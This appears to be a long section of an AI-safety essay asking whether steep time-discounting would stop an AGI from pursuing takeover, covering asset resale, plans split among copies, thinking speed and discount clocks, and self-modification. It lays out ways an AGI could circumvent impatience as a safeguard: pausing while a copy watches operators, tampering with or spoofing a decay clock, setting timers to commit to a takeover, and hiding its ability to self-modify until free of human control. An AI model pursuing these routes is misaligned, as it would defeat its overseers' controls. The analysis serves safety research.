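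At a market interest rate of 5% a year, an asset that will pay 1,000 in ten years is worth about 614 now (1,000/1.05^10). To an owner who discounts at 50% a year and can't sell it, it is worth about 17 (1,000/1.5^10). If acquiring the asset takes 200 units of money or effort, an owner this impatient shouldn't acquire it to keep, but would gain 414 by selling it the same day.

Fisher's example is a piece of land that its owner could use for forestry, farming or mining. Forestry earns nothing for two years, $300 in the third year, $400 in the fourth and $500 a year from then on. Farming earns a steady $450 a year. Mining earns $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until the mine is exhausted. The table gives Fisher's values at a 4% interest rate, and adds what each use would be worth to someone who discounts at 50% a year and can neither borrow nor sell.

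| Use of the land | Value in a 4% market | Value at 50% a year, without a market |
|---|---|---|
| Forestry | $11,300 | $365 |
| Farming | $11,250 | $900 |
| Mining | $9,450 | $3,214 |

An impatient landowner who can't sell the land opens a mine. If there is a market for the land, even the most impatient owner should plant trees, the slowest investment, and sell the land at once for $11,300. The best choice then depends on the interest rate rather than the owner's patience. At 5%, mining becomes best for every owner.

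For an impatient AGI, the important delay would then be the time until it could sell the asset, not the time until the asset paid out. With a half-life of one day, a payment of 1,000 in ten years would be weighted by about 10^−1,100. But if the AGI could acquire the asset for 10 units and sell it for 614, then by the break-even formula it would be willing to wait almost six days for a buyer. The asset might be a contract, a company, computing power or access to someone's servers. Selling it would leave the AGI with no lasting power of its own, but the buyer might have long-range plans for the asset.

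Trading lets an owner rely on other people's patience, but it doesn't make anyone more patient. Suppose ten people each own the asset for a year before it pays 1,000. If they all discount at 5%, the price starts at 614 and rises by 5% a year. If they all discount at 50%, nobody will pay more than 667 with a year to go or 444 with two years to go, and today's price is only 17. A short holding period is therefore different from a steep discount rate. We can infer from Dias Henriques settling within a fortnight that he expected another buyer, but not how impatient he was.

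Fisher argues that an economy's interest rate depends on how impatient people are as well as on the investments available to them. If impatient AGIs came to own much of the world's wealth and borrowed against it, they would push interest rates up, making long projects less profitable.

### Dividing a plan among copies

Without a patient buyer, an AGI might try to divide a long plan among copies of itself, each responsible for one short step. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) shows how this could work in principle. At every step, agents bid for the right to act. The winner changes the state of the task and sells the result to the winner of the next auction. Each agent looks only one step ahead, but the final reward passes back through the chain as a series of prices. Under the right auction rules, it is an equilibrium for every agent to bid the true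 long-run value of its action, and those bids make the group act optimally.

The proof requires at least two copies of every agent. In one test, agents had to move along a chain of six positions to earn a reward of 0.8 at the end. Under the auction rules in which each seller receives what the buyer pays, agents without copies learned to bid almost nothing because no rival forced them to bid more. This left agents earlier in the chain with little to gain.

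Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, tried a similar market with language models and likewise found that it collapsed when a step had only one possible buyer. They also argue that identical agents bid each other's profit down to zero, so none has a reason to take part. The market worked best with agents that were similar but not identical. An AGI that copied itself would have to make its copies differ or give them some other reason to take part.

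These systems compensate for short foresight, but not for steep discounting. Chang and colleagues multiply each payment by the discount factor γ as it passes back. With γ = 0.99, the agent taking the first of five steps could pay up to 0.77 for a final reward of 0.8. With γ = 0.5, it could pay only 0.05. If every step also took effort worth 0.01, the chain could be up to 58 steps long at γ = 0.99 but only six at γ = 0.5. Dividing the same plan into more, shorter steps would not help, because the payments would still shrink according to the plan's total length.

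The copies would also have to learn what each step is worth. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a similar market in which agents that bid too much run out of money and drop out, so the surviving bids come to match the true values. The argument depends on the same situations recurring. A takeover would happen at most once, so the market could not correct its prices by trial and error.

The original AGI could instead pay its copies from money it already had. They would then work for their quick rewards, as the monthly workers did. If their half-life were one second, even a daily wage would be worthless to them, so the rewards would have to follow almost every action, which software could arrange. Dividing a plan into short, well-paid steps removes the need for patient workers, but the employer must still be patient, because an AGI that discounts a prize to almost nothing will not spend anything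 on pursuing it, whether it does the work itself or hires others.

### Power that is hard to sell

Fisher's theorem assumes that people can trade freely and without risk, and he calls this a "violent" assumption. He writes that someone whose whole wealth is in young forests, and who can't borrow against them, would have to starve or give up some of the land. An AGI whose only prospect was control of a country in ten years would be in a similar position.

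Political control is hard to turn into cash. A buyer would have to believe that the takeover would succeed and that the AGI would keep its promises afterwards, when no court could enforce them. If the buyer thought there was a 1% chance of both, a claim on 1,000 in ten years would sell for about 6 at a 5% interest rate. That is less than the 17 it is worth to an owner who discounts at 50% a year and is certain of success. To make the sale, the AGI would also have to reveal its plan to people who might report it.

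Fisher also observes that society as a whole can't borrow, because there is nobody outside it to trade with. Similarly, an AGI could sell one company to another, but if it took over the world, no independent buyer would be left. It would have to sell its claims before the takeover, when they were least credible.

Even ordinary trades on the Amsterdam share market depended on trust. In a forward contract, two traders agreed on a price for a share to be sold at a later date, and neither paid anything upfront. If the share price had moved a long way by then, one of them had a strong reason to back out. Petram finds that at first only wealthy merchants with good reputations used these contracts. More people could take part once traders began to use loans secured on the shares, because a lender could sell the shares if the borrower didn't pay. An AGI with no reputation or legal standing would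 probably have to offer collateral too, so it would need to own something valuable before it could borrow much.

These obstacles are much smaller for the kinds of power that people trade every day. Money is easy to spend, and computing power has a market price. An impatient AGI might therefore seek a good deal of power to resell quickly, without wanting to rule anyone.

### Who would start a long project

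The people who founded the Dutch East India Company were not obviously impatient. Suppose a subscriber discounted at the average human rate of 33% a year, paid in equal parts from 1603 to 1606, and meant to hold the share until the settlement due in 1612. Investing would have been worthwhile only if the subscriber expected to get back about nine times the investment. Some may have hoped for that, but it seems more likely that many were less impatient than people appear in experiments, or counted on being able to sell their shares early.

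We also hear mostly about institutions that survived. Projects that failed because workers lost interest or investors withdrew would leave less of a record, so famous examples make it look easier than it is to sustain a long project with short-term rewards.

Some evidence suggests that a short-sighted agent on its own invests too little. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which language-model agents choose between bidding for work now and training for better work later. Agents that reasoned only one period ahead bid for more work than they would have under the best investment strategy. These agents had limited foresight rather than a preference for early rewards, but both lead an agent to neglect training. Nothing in the history of long-lived companies suggests that a short-sighted agent would start building one unless it enjoyed the early stages or gained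 something else from them quickly.

Fisher's theorem provides an exception. An impatient founder would start a fifty-year project if investors would buy it soon enough and for more than the founder had put in. After the sale, the founder would have no reason to stay, and whether the project continued would depend on the new owners.

An impatient AGI could also join someone else's project. A person with a twenty-year plan to gain power could hire it for one task at a time and pay it as it finished each one. The AGI would not have to value the final result or even know about it. If the AGI discounted more steeply, its employer would have to pay it sooner, but this would not make the employer less patient.

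## Fast thinking and the clock that discounting runs on

If an AGI thinks much faster than a person, it could do years of human work in days, so a plan that seems too slow for an impatient agent might not be too slow for the AGI. Much of a takeover could consist of planning, writing software, finding weaknesses in computer systems and preparing arguments for particular people, all of which fast thinking could speed up. Steep discounting would then restrain a fast-thinking AGI less than it seems to. How much less depends on the discount clock, the measure of time that the AGI's discounting follows. This could be wall-clock time or the AGI's own time, which passes more quickly the faster it thinks.

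### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose a plan needs W years of thinking at human speed and P years of waiting for things the AGI can't hurry, such as deliveries or other people's decisions. If the AGI thinks s times as fast as a human, the plan lasts

By the wall clock: W/s + P

In the AGI's own time: W + sP

A faster AGI finishes its thinking sooner by the wall clock, but the waiting seems longer to it. Suppose a plan requires 10 years of waiting (W) and half a year of thinking (P), and the agent discounts exponentially with a half-life of one year. If the prize is worth 1,000 times the immediate alternative (M = 1,000), the agent will wait up to 9.97 half-lives. If M = 2^100, it will wait up to 100 half-lives.

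| Agent | Delay in half-lives | M = 1,000 | M = 2^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10.5 | Declines | Accepts |
| 100 times faster, wall clock | 0.6 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 100 times faster, own clock | 60 | Declines | Accepts |

For M = 1,000, the human-speed agent narrowly declines. If its discounting follows the wall clock, a speed-up of only 6% would change its decision. Designers who tested an AGI's impatience on slow hardware and then moved it to faster hardware could lose the safeguard without any change in the AGI's preferences. To deter the agent that thinks 100 times faster, they would need a half-life under 22 days instead of a year.

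If an AGI discounts by its own subjective time, faster thinking makes it more impatient in wall-clock time. A subjective half-life of one year at s = 100 is 3.65 days of wall-clock time. An AGI that discounted like the average person, with a subjective half-life of 2.4 years, would have a wall-clock half-life of about 1.8 days if it thought 500 times as fast. That is short enough to deter it from even the half-year takeover worth 2^100 times the alternative. But it would also refuse the month-long task discussed earlier, which required a half-life of at least nine days.

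Human discounting is closer to hyperbolic than exponential, which weakens the restraint from discounting even when it runs on the AGI's own time. A hyperbolic discounter that values a prize half as much when it is a year away would wait up to 999 years for a prize with M = 1,000, so it accepts the plan in all three rows of the table. With discounting on its own clock, it would decline the plan only if it thought almost 2,000 times as fast as a human.

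### Which clock a brain-like AGI would have

Reinforcement-learning systems usually measure time in steps. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) distinguishes algorithmic time, the number of steps an agent has taken, from physical time. As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, however long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, which take 100 seconds at one step per second but only one second at 100 steps per second. If faster hardware lets the agent take more steps per second, the same γ therefore makes it look less far ahead in physical time.

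Programmers can tie the discount to physical time instead by changing γ whenever they change the length of a step. The rule, as *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) gives it, is

γ_δ = γ^δ

where δ is the length of a step and γ is the discount factor for one unit of physical time. For a half-life of one day, the factor per step is about 0.972 with hour-long steps and 0.997 with six-minute steps. If the programmers made the AGI ten times faster but left the factor at 0.972, the half-life would shrink from a day to 2.4 hours.

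De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, add that many algorithms assume fixed-length steps, although the physical world keeps changing while an agent decides and step lengths can vary at random. An AGI's thoughts would probably vary in length too. Programmers who wanted a wall-clock discount would then have to measure the duration of every step instead of correcting γ once.

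No one has found a counter of this kind in the brain, but the brain does keep time. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex in Temporal Cognition* (Romero Sosa, Buonomano and Izquierdo, 2021) points out that the usual hyperbolic formula requires an animal to have an internal timer that measures the delay. Researchers have linked timing to many areas, including the cerebellum, striatum, hippocampus and several parts of the cortex. One hypothesis is that most neural circuits can track time if their function depends on it. Designers who copied the brain closely might therefore find no single clock to adjust.

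Speeding up the whole brain would presumably speed up all these timers, so the same wait would register as longer. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that helps to assess the value of options, often makes animals choose more impulsively. In their review, Romero Sosa and colleagues suggest that the damage might make the timers run fast, so that animals overestimate delays, though they think this less likely than other explanations. Some studies also found that the damage had no effect or made animals more patient.

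These timers matter most for delays an agent experiences directly. People also discount delays that are only described to them, such as "$30 in a week", using what they have learned about weeks. A brain-like AGI would also learn about calendars, so when its planner imagined a takeover that would succeed next June, it could discount by the date, however fast its circuits ran. But an AGI that had always thought 100 times faster than a human would have learned that it does almost two years' worth of human thinking in a week, and it might come to see a week as a long time.

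So the critic could discount in the AGI's own time while the planner uses wall-clock time. Since the planner matters more for a takeover, designers shouldn't count on discounting in the AGI's own time for protection unless they have built it into the planner and checked that it works there.

Whether discounting follows subjective time or the wall clock also depends on why the AGI discounts. In a forum post, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, Jacob Cannell imagines minds that think a million times faster than people and argues that they would turn inwards, because expanding into space would take so long in their subjective time. One commenter objected to linking the discount rate with subjective time, and thought a machine's natural discount rate would depend more on how long it expected to keep receiving rewards and how far ahead it could predict better than by guessing.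 If operators review the AGI every January and may switch it off then, discounting for that risk would follow the wall clock, because thinking faster doesn't make the review happen sooner.

### Pausing while the world catches up

Other commenters on Cannell's post pointed out that a fast mind doesn't have to run at full speed all the time. One said that if he were bored watching a bullet cross a room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. This is a serious loophole for an AGI that discounts in its own time, because the time it spends not thinking doesn't count toward the discount.

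In the example, the half-year of waiting adds 50 years to the plan in the AGI's own time. If the AGI paused throughout that half-year, the total would fall from 60 half-lives to 10. That is still slightly too long for M = 1,000, but the AGI would accept the plan at M = 2,000. A simple alarm program could wake it when the waiting was over. A paused AGI couldn't respond if its operators discovered the plan, but it could leave a copy or an ordinary monitoring program running to watch for this.

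Designers could close the loophole by discounting on both clocks and multiplying the two weights. With a half-life of one year on each, the plan in the example would always be discounted by at least 10.5 half-lives, because it needs 10 years of the AGI's own time for thinking and half a year of calendar time. The AGI would decline the plan at M = 1,000 however fast it thought and however long it paused. Discounting on both clocks would still not deter the AGI at M = 2^100, and copies that shared the thinking could reduce the 10 years.

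### A clock the AGI cannot change

A discount that follows wall-clock time needs a way to measure it. Besides the radioactive-decay clock mentioned earlier, *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests using a process inside the AI whose progress correlates with real time. That is a poor choice for an AGI that might move to faster hardware, because the move would change the correlation.

A decay clock would count particles from a radioactive sample with a known rate of decay. Decay is random, but 10,000 counts would give the elapsed time to within about 1%. No program can slow the decay, but a program, or a person it had persuaded, could interfere with the detector, the cable or the software that reads the count. Covering part of the sample would lower the count, so less time would seem to have passed. Designers could have the system shut down after an unexpected drop, although an AGI with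 access to the cable might supply false counts.

Whether an AGI would want to interfere with its clock depends on what it cares about. If it prefers rewards that come sooner in real time, slowing the clock gains it nothing, because a reward a year away is still a year away. It would also have worse information about the time. If its planner instead weights each imagined reward by what the clock will show when the reward arrives, stopping the clock becomes attractive.

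Suppose such an AGI has a half-life of one day and is considering a takeover that takes 180 days, with M = 1,000. With a working clock, the prize is worth about 10^−51 times as much as the immediate alternative. If the AGI can stop the clock an hour from now, its planner will count only an hour's delay and value the prize at about 972 times the alternative. Shortening the half-life hardly helps unless it is so short that the AGI won't wait an hour for anything. With a half-life of 10 minutes, the prize would still be worth about 16 times the alternative.

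Programmers can't directly write a preference about real time into a brain-like AGI, because real time is a concept the AGI learns. They can easily write code that multiplies a reward by a number from a clock, but unlike a preference about real time, this gives the AGI a reason to tamper with the clock.

Even a clock that worked perfectly would enforce wall-clock discounting, under which an AGI that thinks 100 times faster would count the plan in the example as 0.6 half-lives long and go ahead with it. Designers would also need a much shorter half-life, based on the fastest speed at which the AGI could ever run.

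### How fast an AGI would think

Published estimates of s range from about human speed to a million or more. Cannell gets a million by assuming that brain-like circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles, at billions of cycles per second. Such a mind would live through a year every 30 seconds, so even a human discounting half-life of 2.4 years, measured in the AGI's own time, would last 77 seconds of real time.

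*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, rejects this way of estimating. A graphics processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but a matrix multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A language model needs perhaps 200 of these in sequence to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), which limits it to about 50 tokens a second. In the comments, the author puts this at roughly 20 words a second, compared with one for a person typing quickly. More chips could serve more users at once, but wouldn't make a single chain of thought much faster.

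An engineer who works on AI chips replied that dedicated circuits for every connection in a model could run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, these circuits would take up about 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build this, because slower, shared hardware earns more for the same silicon, and because the physical world would limit research at much lower speeds. The post's author called the idea speculative, partly because signals would take too long to cross so much silicon.

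*Ultra Instinct* (2025) estimates that language models reacted about once or twice a second in July 2025, while people in conversation react 5 to 10 times a second. A model could therefore write faster than a person but take longer to start answering.

These figures come from language models, and a brain-like AGI would use different algorithms. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines a brain-like superintelligence spending a day mastering an unfamiliar subject, which he equates to "months or years of subjective time". Two months in a day would be a speed-up of about 60 times, and two years would be about 730 times.

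His reasons for optimism about hardware support a more modest claim. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He estimated that copying the brain's algorithms would take at most 10^14 operations a second, about what the PC's graphics card can do. He also listed ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The most likely, he thought, was that researchers would miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force. In 2024 he raised his estimate of how much information a brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes but kept the 75% figure.

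If Byrnes is right, a thousand such cards could run a thousand AGIs at human speed, which isn't the same as one AGI thinking a thousand times faster. The difference may not matter for work that divides easily, since either arrangement would finish it sooner in wall-clock time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes powerful AI as working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At these speeds, the choice of clock can change the agent's decision. At s = 10, the plan with W = 10 and P = 0.5 takes 1.5 years by the wall clock and 15 years in the AGI's own time. For M = 1,000, the agent accepts the plan if it discounts by the wall clock and declines it if it discounts by its own time. The same happens at s = 100.

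### Which plans remain slow

Amodei adds that such an AI may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it uses. The share of a takeover that would be spent waiting is harder to estimate than s. The table assumes an AGI that thinks 100 times faster than a human, and uses rough, invented values of W and P to show how much the answer could vary between plans.

| Plan | W | P | By the wall clock | In the AGI's own time |
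|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a badly defended network | 1 year | 1 day | 4.7 days | 1.3 years |
| Win over an official in a series of conversations | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 8 years |
| Get a candidate elected | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 201 years |
| Build a chip factory | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years | 302 years |

With a half-life of one year and M = 1,000, the agent's limit is just under 10 years. It would accept all four plans if its discounting followed a wall clock, but if its discounting followed its own clock, it would turn down the election and the factory unless it paused while it waited.

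Thinking faster can prevent mistakes and improve the schedule, but it can't remove delays that come from outside the AGI. Elections happen on dates set by law, and voters need time to hear about a candidate. A factory needs permits, concrete that has set and machines that other companies have to build. Persuasion involves less waiting. The other person still reads and replies at human speed, but an AGI that thinks 100 times faster can do almost 17 minutes of human thinking in a ten-second pause, and it could hold many conversations at once. Software work involves the least waiting; for example, OpenAI's agents took days to hack Hugging Face in July 2026.

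The wait also limits how short a half-life designers need, however fast the AGI thinks. The 18-day half-life that deters a half-year takeover with M = 1,000 would work at any thinking speed, because faster thinking wouldn't shorten the half-year. To deter the network break-in, the half-life would have to be under 11 hours at s = 100, and under about two and a half hours if the AGI thought so fast that only the one-day wait was left. With a half-life that short, an AGI would do few useful jobs without rewards along the way.

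Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much waiting will remain. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects the effect of greater intelligence to fall between two extremes and vary by task. He rejects both the view that it would transform everything at once and the view that real-world data and social factors would leave it little to add. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), thinks human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

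A commenter in the forum discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* makes the opposite objection, seeing no argument for assuming that AIs will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster for five to ten years. If AIs outperform top experts in 2027 and whoever is in charge goes as fast as possible, the commenter expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That growth would require building far faster than people ever have, so even the factory's three years might not be a safe assumption.

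Cowen's constraints slow down anyone who has to work through institutions. They would slow an AGI less if it were willing to break the law, since it wouldn't wait for a permit or an election if it had a quicker way to get what it wanted. The relevant P is therefore the wait on the quickest route to power, even if people would normally take a slower one.

Byrnes expects the quickest route to power to be short. He borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or closed off, such as unsecured computer chips and people who are easy to manipulate. A more competent AGI would find more of them. He also thinks the world may already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, in which case an AGI wouldn't have to build factories before taking control. If it needed a data centre, it could wait years for a new one or spend a few days breaking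 into a running one, and the more impatient it was, the more it would prefer to break in.

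## Whether an impatient AGI would stay impatient

The calculations so far assume that the AGI's discounting is fixed. But an AGI would be software, which is easier to edit than a human brain, so it might rewrite its own code, persuade someone else to do so, or build a different AI to take over its work. Its developers might also decide that a more patient product would sell better. Whether the AGI itself would want a change depends largely on the shape of its discount curve.

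### Disagreeing with a later self

An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plans when the time comes, provided it has learned nothing new. A hyperbolic discounter often isn't time-consistent, because it may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one once it is close. An AGI that foresaw this would have a reason to bind its later self, as with the contracts discussed earlier, or to rewrite its preferences so that it would still want to wait.

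The same reversal can make an AGI want a future takeover that it would never choose to start immediately. Suppose a hyperbolic AGI values a reward half as much when it is one second away, and that giving up 1 unit would start a takeover that brings 1,000 units a day later. If it has to give up the unit now, the takeover is worth only 0.012 units to it, so it declines. If the same choice is 90 seconds away, the unit is worth 0.0110 and the takeover 0.0116, so it prefers that its later self go ahead. It could commit to this by setting a program to start the takeover on a timer. An hour ahead, the commitment would be worth only about 0.01 units to the AGI, so it would have to be easy to make, as setting a timer is.

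An agent that can't commit itself to a plan may have to accept a smaller reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, treat an agent's later selves as the other players in a game. In their example, the agent can take a reward worth 8 now or start a plan worth 9. But its next self would prefer to take a quick reward partway through, which would make the plan worth only 5, so the agent does best to take the 8. Removing an AGI's means of committing itself could prevent some long plans in the same way.

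An agent that doesn't foresee its own reversals can do much worse. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and collect the 3/4.

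They prove that discounting is time-consistent only if the weights an agent gives to future dates stay in the same proportions as the agent gets older. If the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting qualifies, a result they credit to Robert Strotz. A fixed deadline, like the one in the oracle proposal, also qualifies because it depends on the date rather than the delay.

### Rewriting the discount curve

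Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI could easily turn out time-inconsistent. Economists usually assume exponential discounting because it is easy to work with, not because rationality requires it. If an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount curves are. An AGI that took its preferences from human brains could inherit our inconsistency.

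*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* predicts that such an AI would remove its hyperbolic discounting. In Miller and Yampolskiy's version of this change, the AGI keeps the hyperbola but measures delays from the date of the change. Before the change, it gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Once m days have passed since the change, the weight is 1/(1 + t + m). The AGI no longer reverses its preferences, but it becomes more patient every day, because the delay that halves a reward's value is now 1 + m days. That delay grows from one day to 31 days after a month and 366 days after a year. After a year, the AGI would wait up to about nine years for a prize ten times as large as the immediate alternative, compared with nine days before the change.

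They also give reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences alone. Its creators may have prevented it from changing them, or it may dislike such changes in themselves. It may not need to change them if it can bind its later self in other ways, perhaps by making that self less intelligent or less well informed, so that the later self defers to the earlier plan. An AGI in a race for resources might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on the change. Relativity could also leave it without a single measure of elapsed time. The most worrying possibility is that the AGI waits until humans no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. In that case, the fact that an AGI still discounted hyperbolically would not show that it would continue to do so.

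Developers may remove the time inconsistency themselves because it hurts performance. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares two agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games. Both had access to the elapsed time, but only one was time-consistent, and it scored higher in 33 of the games.

### Why an exponential discounter keeps its rate

An exponential discounter never reverses its preferences between plans merely because time passes, so its later self would still agree with its current ranking. Making itself more patient would only lead it to choose plans it now considers worse.

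Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a more general version of this for agents that discount exponentially. The option to self-modify is harmless if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the future by its current utility function. Their example of what could go wrong is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can type a command that permanently sets its utility to the maximum, leaving it no reason to play chess.

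A similar fault could undermine impatience. An endless series of rewards of 1 is worth 2 to an agent with γ = 0.5 and 100 to an agent with γ = 0.99. If an agent with γ = 0.5 judged its future by the discount factor it would have later, it could make that future look 50 times better by raising γ to 0.99. Byrnes's brain-like planner seems less likely to make this mistake, because it judges an imagined future by the values it has learned so far. It would still have to predict how the change would affect its behaviour.

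Everitt and colleagues also assume that a self-modification doesn't affect how the rest of the world responds. In practice, someone might reward an AGI for modifying itself. An AGI whose discounting has a half-life of one day gives everything more than 30 days away about a billionth of the total weight, so it would accept a small reward today for agreeing to become patient next month. Although an agent that discounts exponentially has no reason of its own to change its discount rate, it has almost no reason to protect the rate it will have later.

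### Building a patient successor

The same indifference applies to any AI the AGI builds. A commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* pointed out that an AI with extreme discounting doesn't care whether a successor shares its discount rate, as long as the successor does the right things in its first five minutes.

Suppose an AGI discounts the future with a half-life of one minute and is designing a successor to make paperclips. A patient successor and an impatient one would make equally many paperclips in the first hour, after which the patient one would stop and spend years gaining power. The AGI gives everything after that first hour about 10^−18 of the total weight. If making the successor impatient took one extra second, the AGI would lose about 1% of the total discounted value to the delay, so it would leave the successor patient.

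The gap is smaller if the AGI copies itself, since the copy would be just as impatient. It is also smaller if a patient successor would start investing immediately, because the AGI would lose paperclips that it cares about. The most dangerous successor would be patient enough to deliver paperclips quickly at first because it expected to benefit later from having done so.

An AGI might also build a successor because its employer rewards it for the work the same day. AI systems already help with such work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involve launching them. If an impatient AGI did this work, its developers would have to check the successor's discounting themselves.

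### Small errors that grow

A perfect optimiser might protect its goals, but no real system chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) extend Everitt and colleagues' model to imperfect agents, including impatient ones, whose discount factor is lower than the correct one. They prove that if impatience is an agent's only imperfection, the limit on how much value it can lose is the same whether or not it can modify itself, and doesn't grow over time.

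That limit can still be high. By definition, an exponential discounter values a full reward at every step of its first half-life as much as a full reward at every step afterwards, so it might choose the first over the second. If its half-life is a tenth of the correct one, this choice loses about 87% of the maximum possible value, measured with the correct half-life. The loss comes from the impatience itself, and self-modification doesn't make it worse.

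Agents that sometimes choose badly are different. Suppose an agent's choices cost it at most ε in discounted value, judged from the start. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so the agent can tolerate a later loss as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could still gain. With ε = 0.001, the limit reaches that maximum after about 1,150 steps if γ is 0.99, but after only 12 steps if γ is 0.5. The more steeply an agent discounts, the sooner a careless self-modification could ruin its later behaviour.

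This is a worst case, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that humans never correct it. They stress that not every such agent would do this badly. The theorem also doesn't predict that the agent would become patient, since the damage could equally leave it useless. But it does undermine the hope that an AGI would preserve its steep discounting because it cares about its goals, since an agent that discounts steeply cares little about what happens to those goals later.

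### Does long-term planning emerge anyway?

In forum arguments about myopia, some people doubt that a capable AGI could have only short-range goals, though they consider such an AGI very unnatural rather than impossible. They argue that even an agent with short-range goals has to learn that a rock keeps its shape, and this knowledge still applies long after those goals have expired. In their view, the kind of thinking that gets things done generalises in the same way, and nobody knows how to separate it from caring about long-range results. They expect that if someone searched for programs that could think about the distant future, the first thousand they found would also care about it. They also argue that parts of the system might develop long-term goals even if the whole was supposed to have none.

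The other side replies that an agent can know a rock will last for centuries without caring that it will. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, and many people are both clever and short-sighted. An AI could want paperclips so urgently that it would always take one now over a hundred in a minute. It might understand long-range planning but would have no motive to use it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The reply assumes that a designer can give the agent a goal and leave its planning ability intact, which shows at most that such an agent could exist. The first argument is about which agents a search or training process would find, and it assumes that the process finds planning and long-range concern together. Neither side has much evidence for its assumption, though the existence of clever, short-sighted people is slight evidence against the first argument.

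Byrnes's picture of the brain partly supports both sides. A brain-like AGI would learn its model of the world separately from its judgements of what is good, so it could know about the distant future without valuing it. But the learned liking for money or influence discussed earlier would make it care about long-lasting things, even if planning for something did not generally lead it to care about that thing.

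A related argument, that a rational AGI would adopt a discount rate that matched reality, such as the market interest rate, rests on a confusion between money and reward. As in Fisher's separation theorem, an agent that can borrow and lend freely will value money at the market rate, however impatient it is to enjoy what the money buys.

Others expect the AGI to treat its impatience as a handicap and try to overcome it, as people try to overcome procrastination. That is plausible if the impatience is a restriction added to an agent with patient goals. But if the agent's goals are themselves impatient, becoming patient would make it worse at achieving them.

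### Learning and the demand for long tasks

Even if the AGI were content to stay impatient, its developers might want it to be more patient. One reason is that a very impatient AI might not bother to improve itself. Suppose an AGI could become 10% more productive for good by practising for an hour, during which it would produce nothing. An exponential discounter would practise only if its half-life were longer than about 7.3 hours. Unless developers made the AGI practise or gave it an immediate reward for learning, they would have to lengthen its half-life.

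Customers also want AI that can do long jobs. The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores.

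*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

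The figure is less precise than it sounds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for an earlier METR estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks in that earlier chart were also well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work. The November update added tasks that need more judgement, with worse results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

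Companies' own records also suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% from March to October 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

A time horizon also measures ability rather than patience, since a model might finish a week of human work in a few hours without valuing a distant reward. But if an AGI worked at human speed and received its only reward at the end of each task, longer tasks would require a longer half-life. By the break-even formula, a 40-hour task worth ten times the immediate alternative requires a half-life of at least 12 hours. If tasks kept doubling in length every 3.6 months, the required half-life would pass 18 days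 in about 19 months. Eighteen days is roughly the longest half-life that would deter a half-year takeover with M = 1,000.

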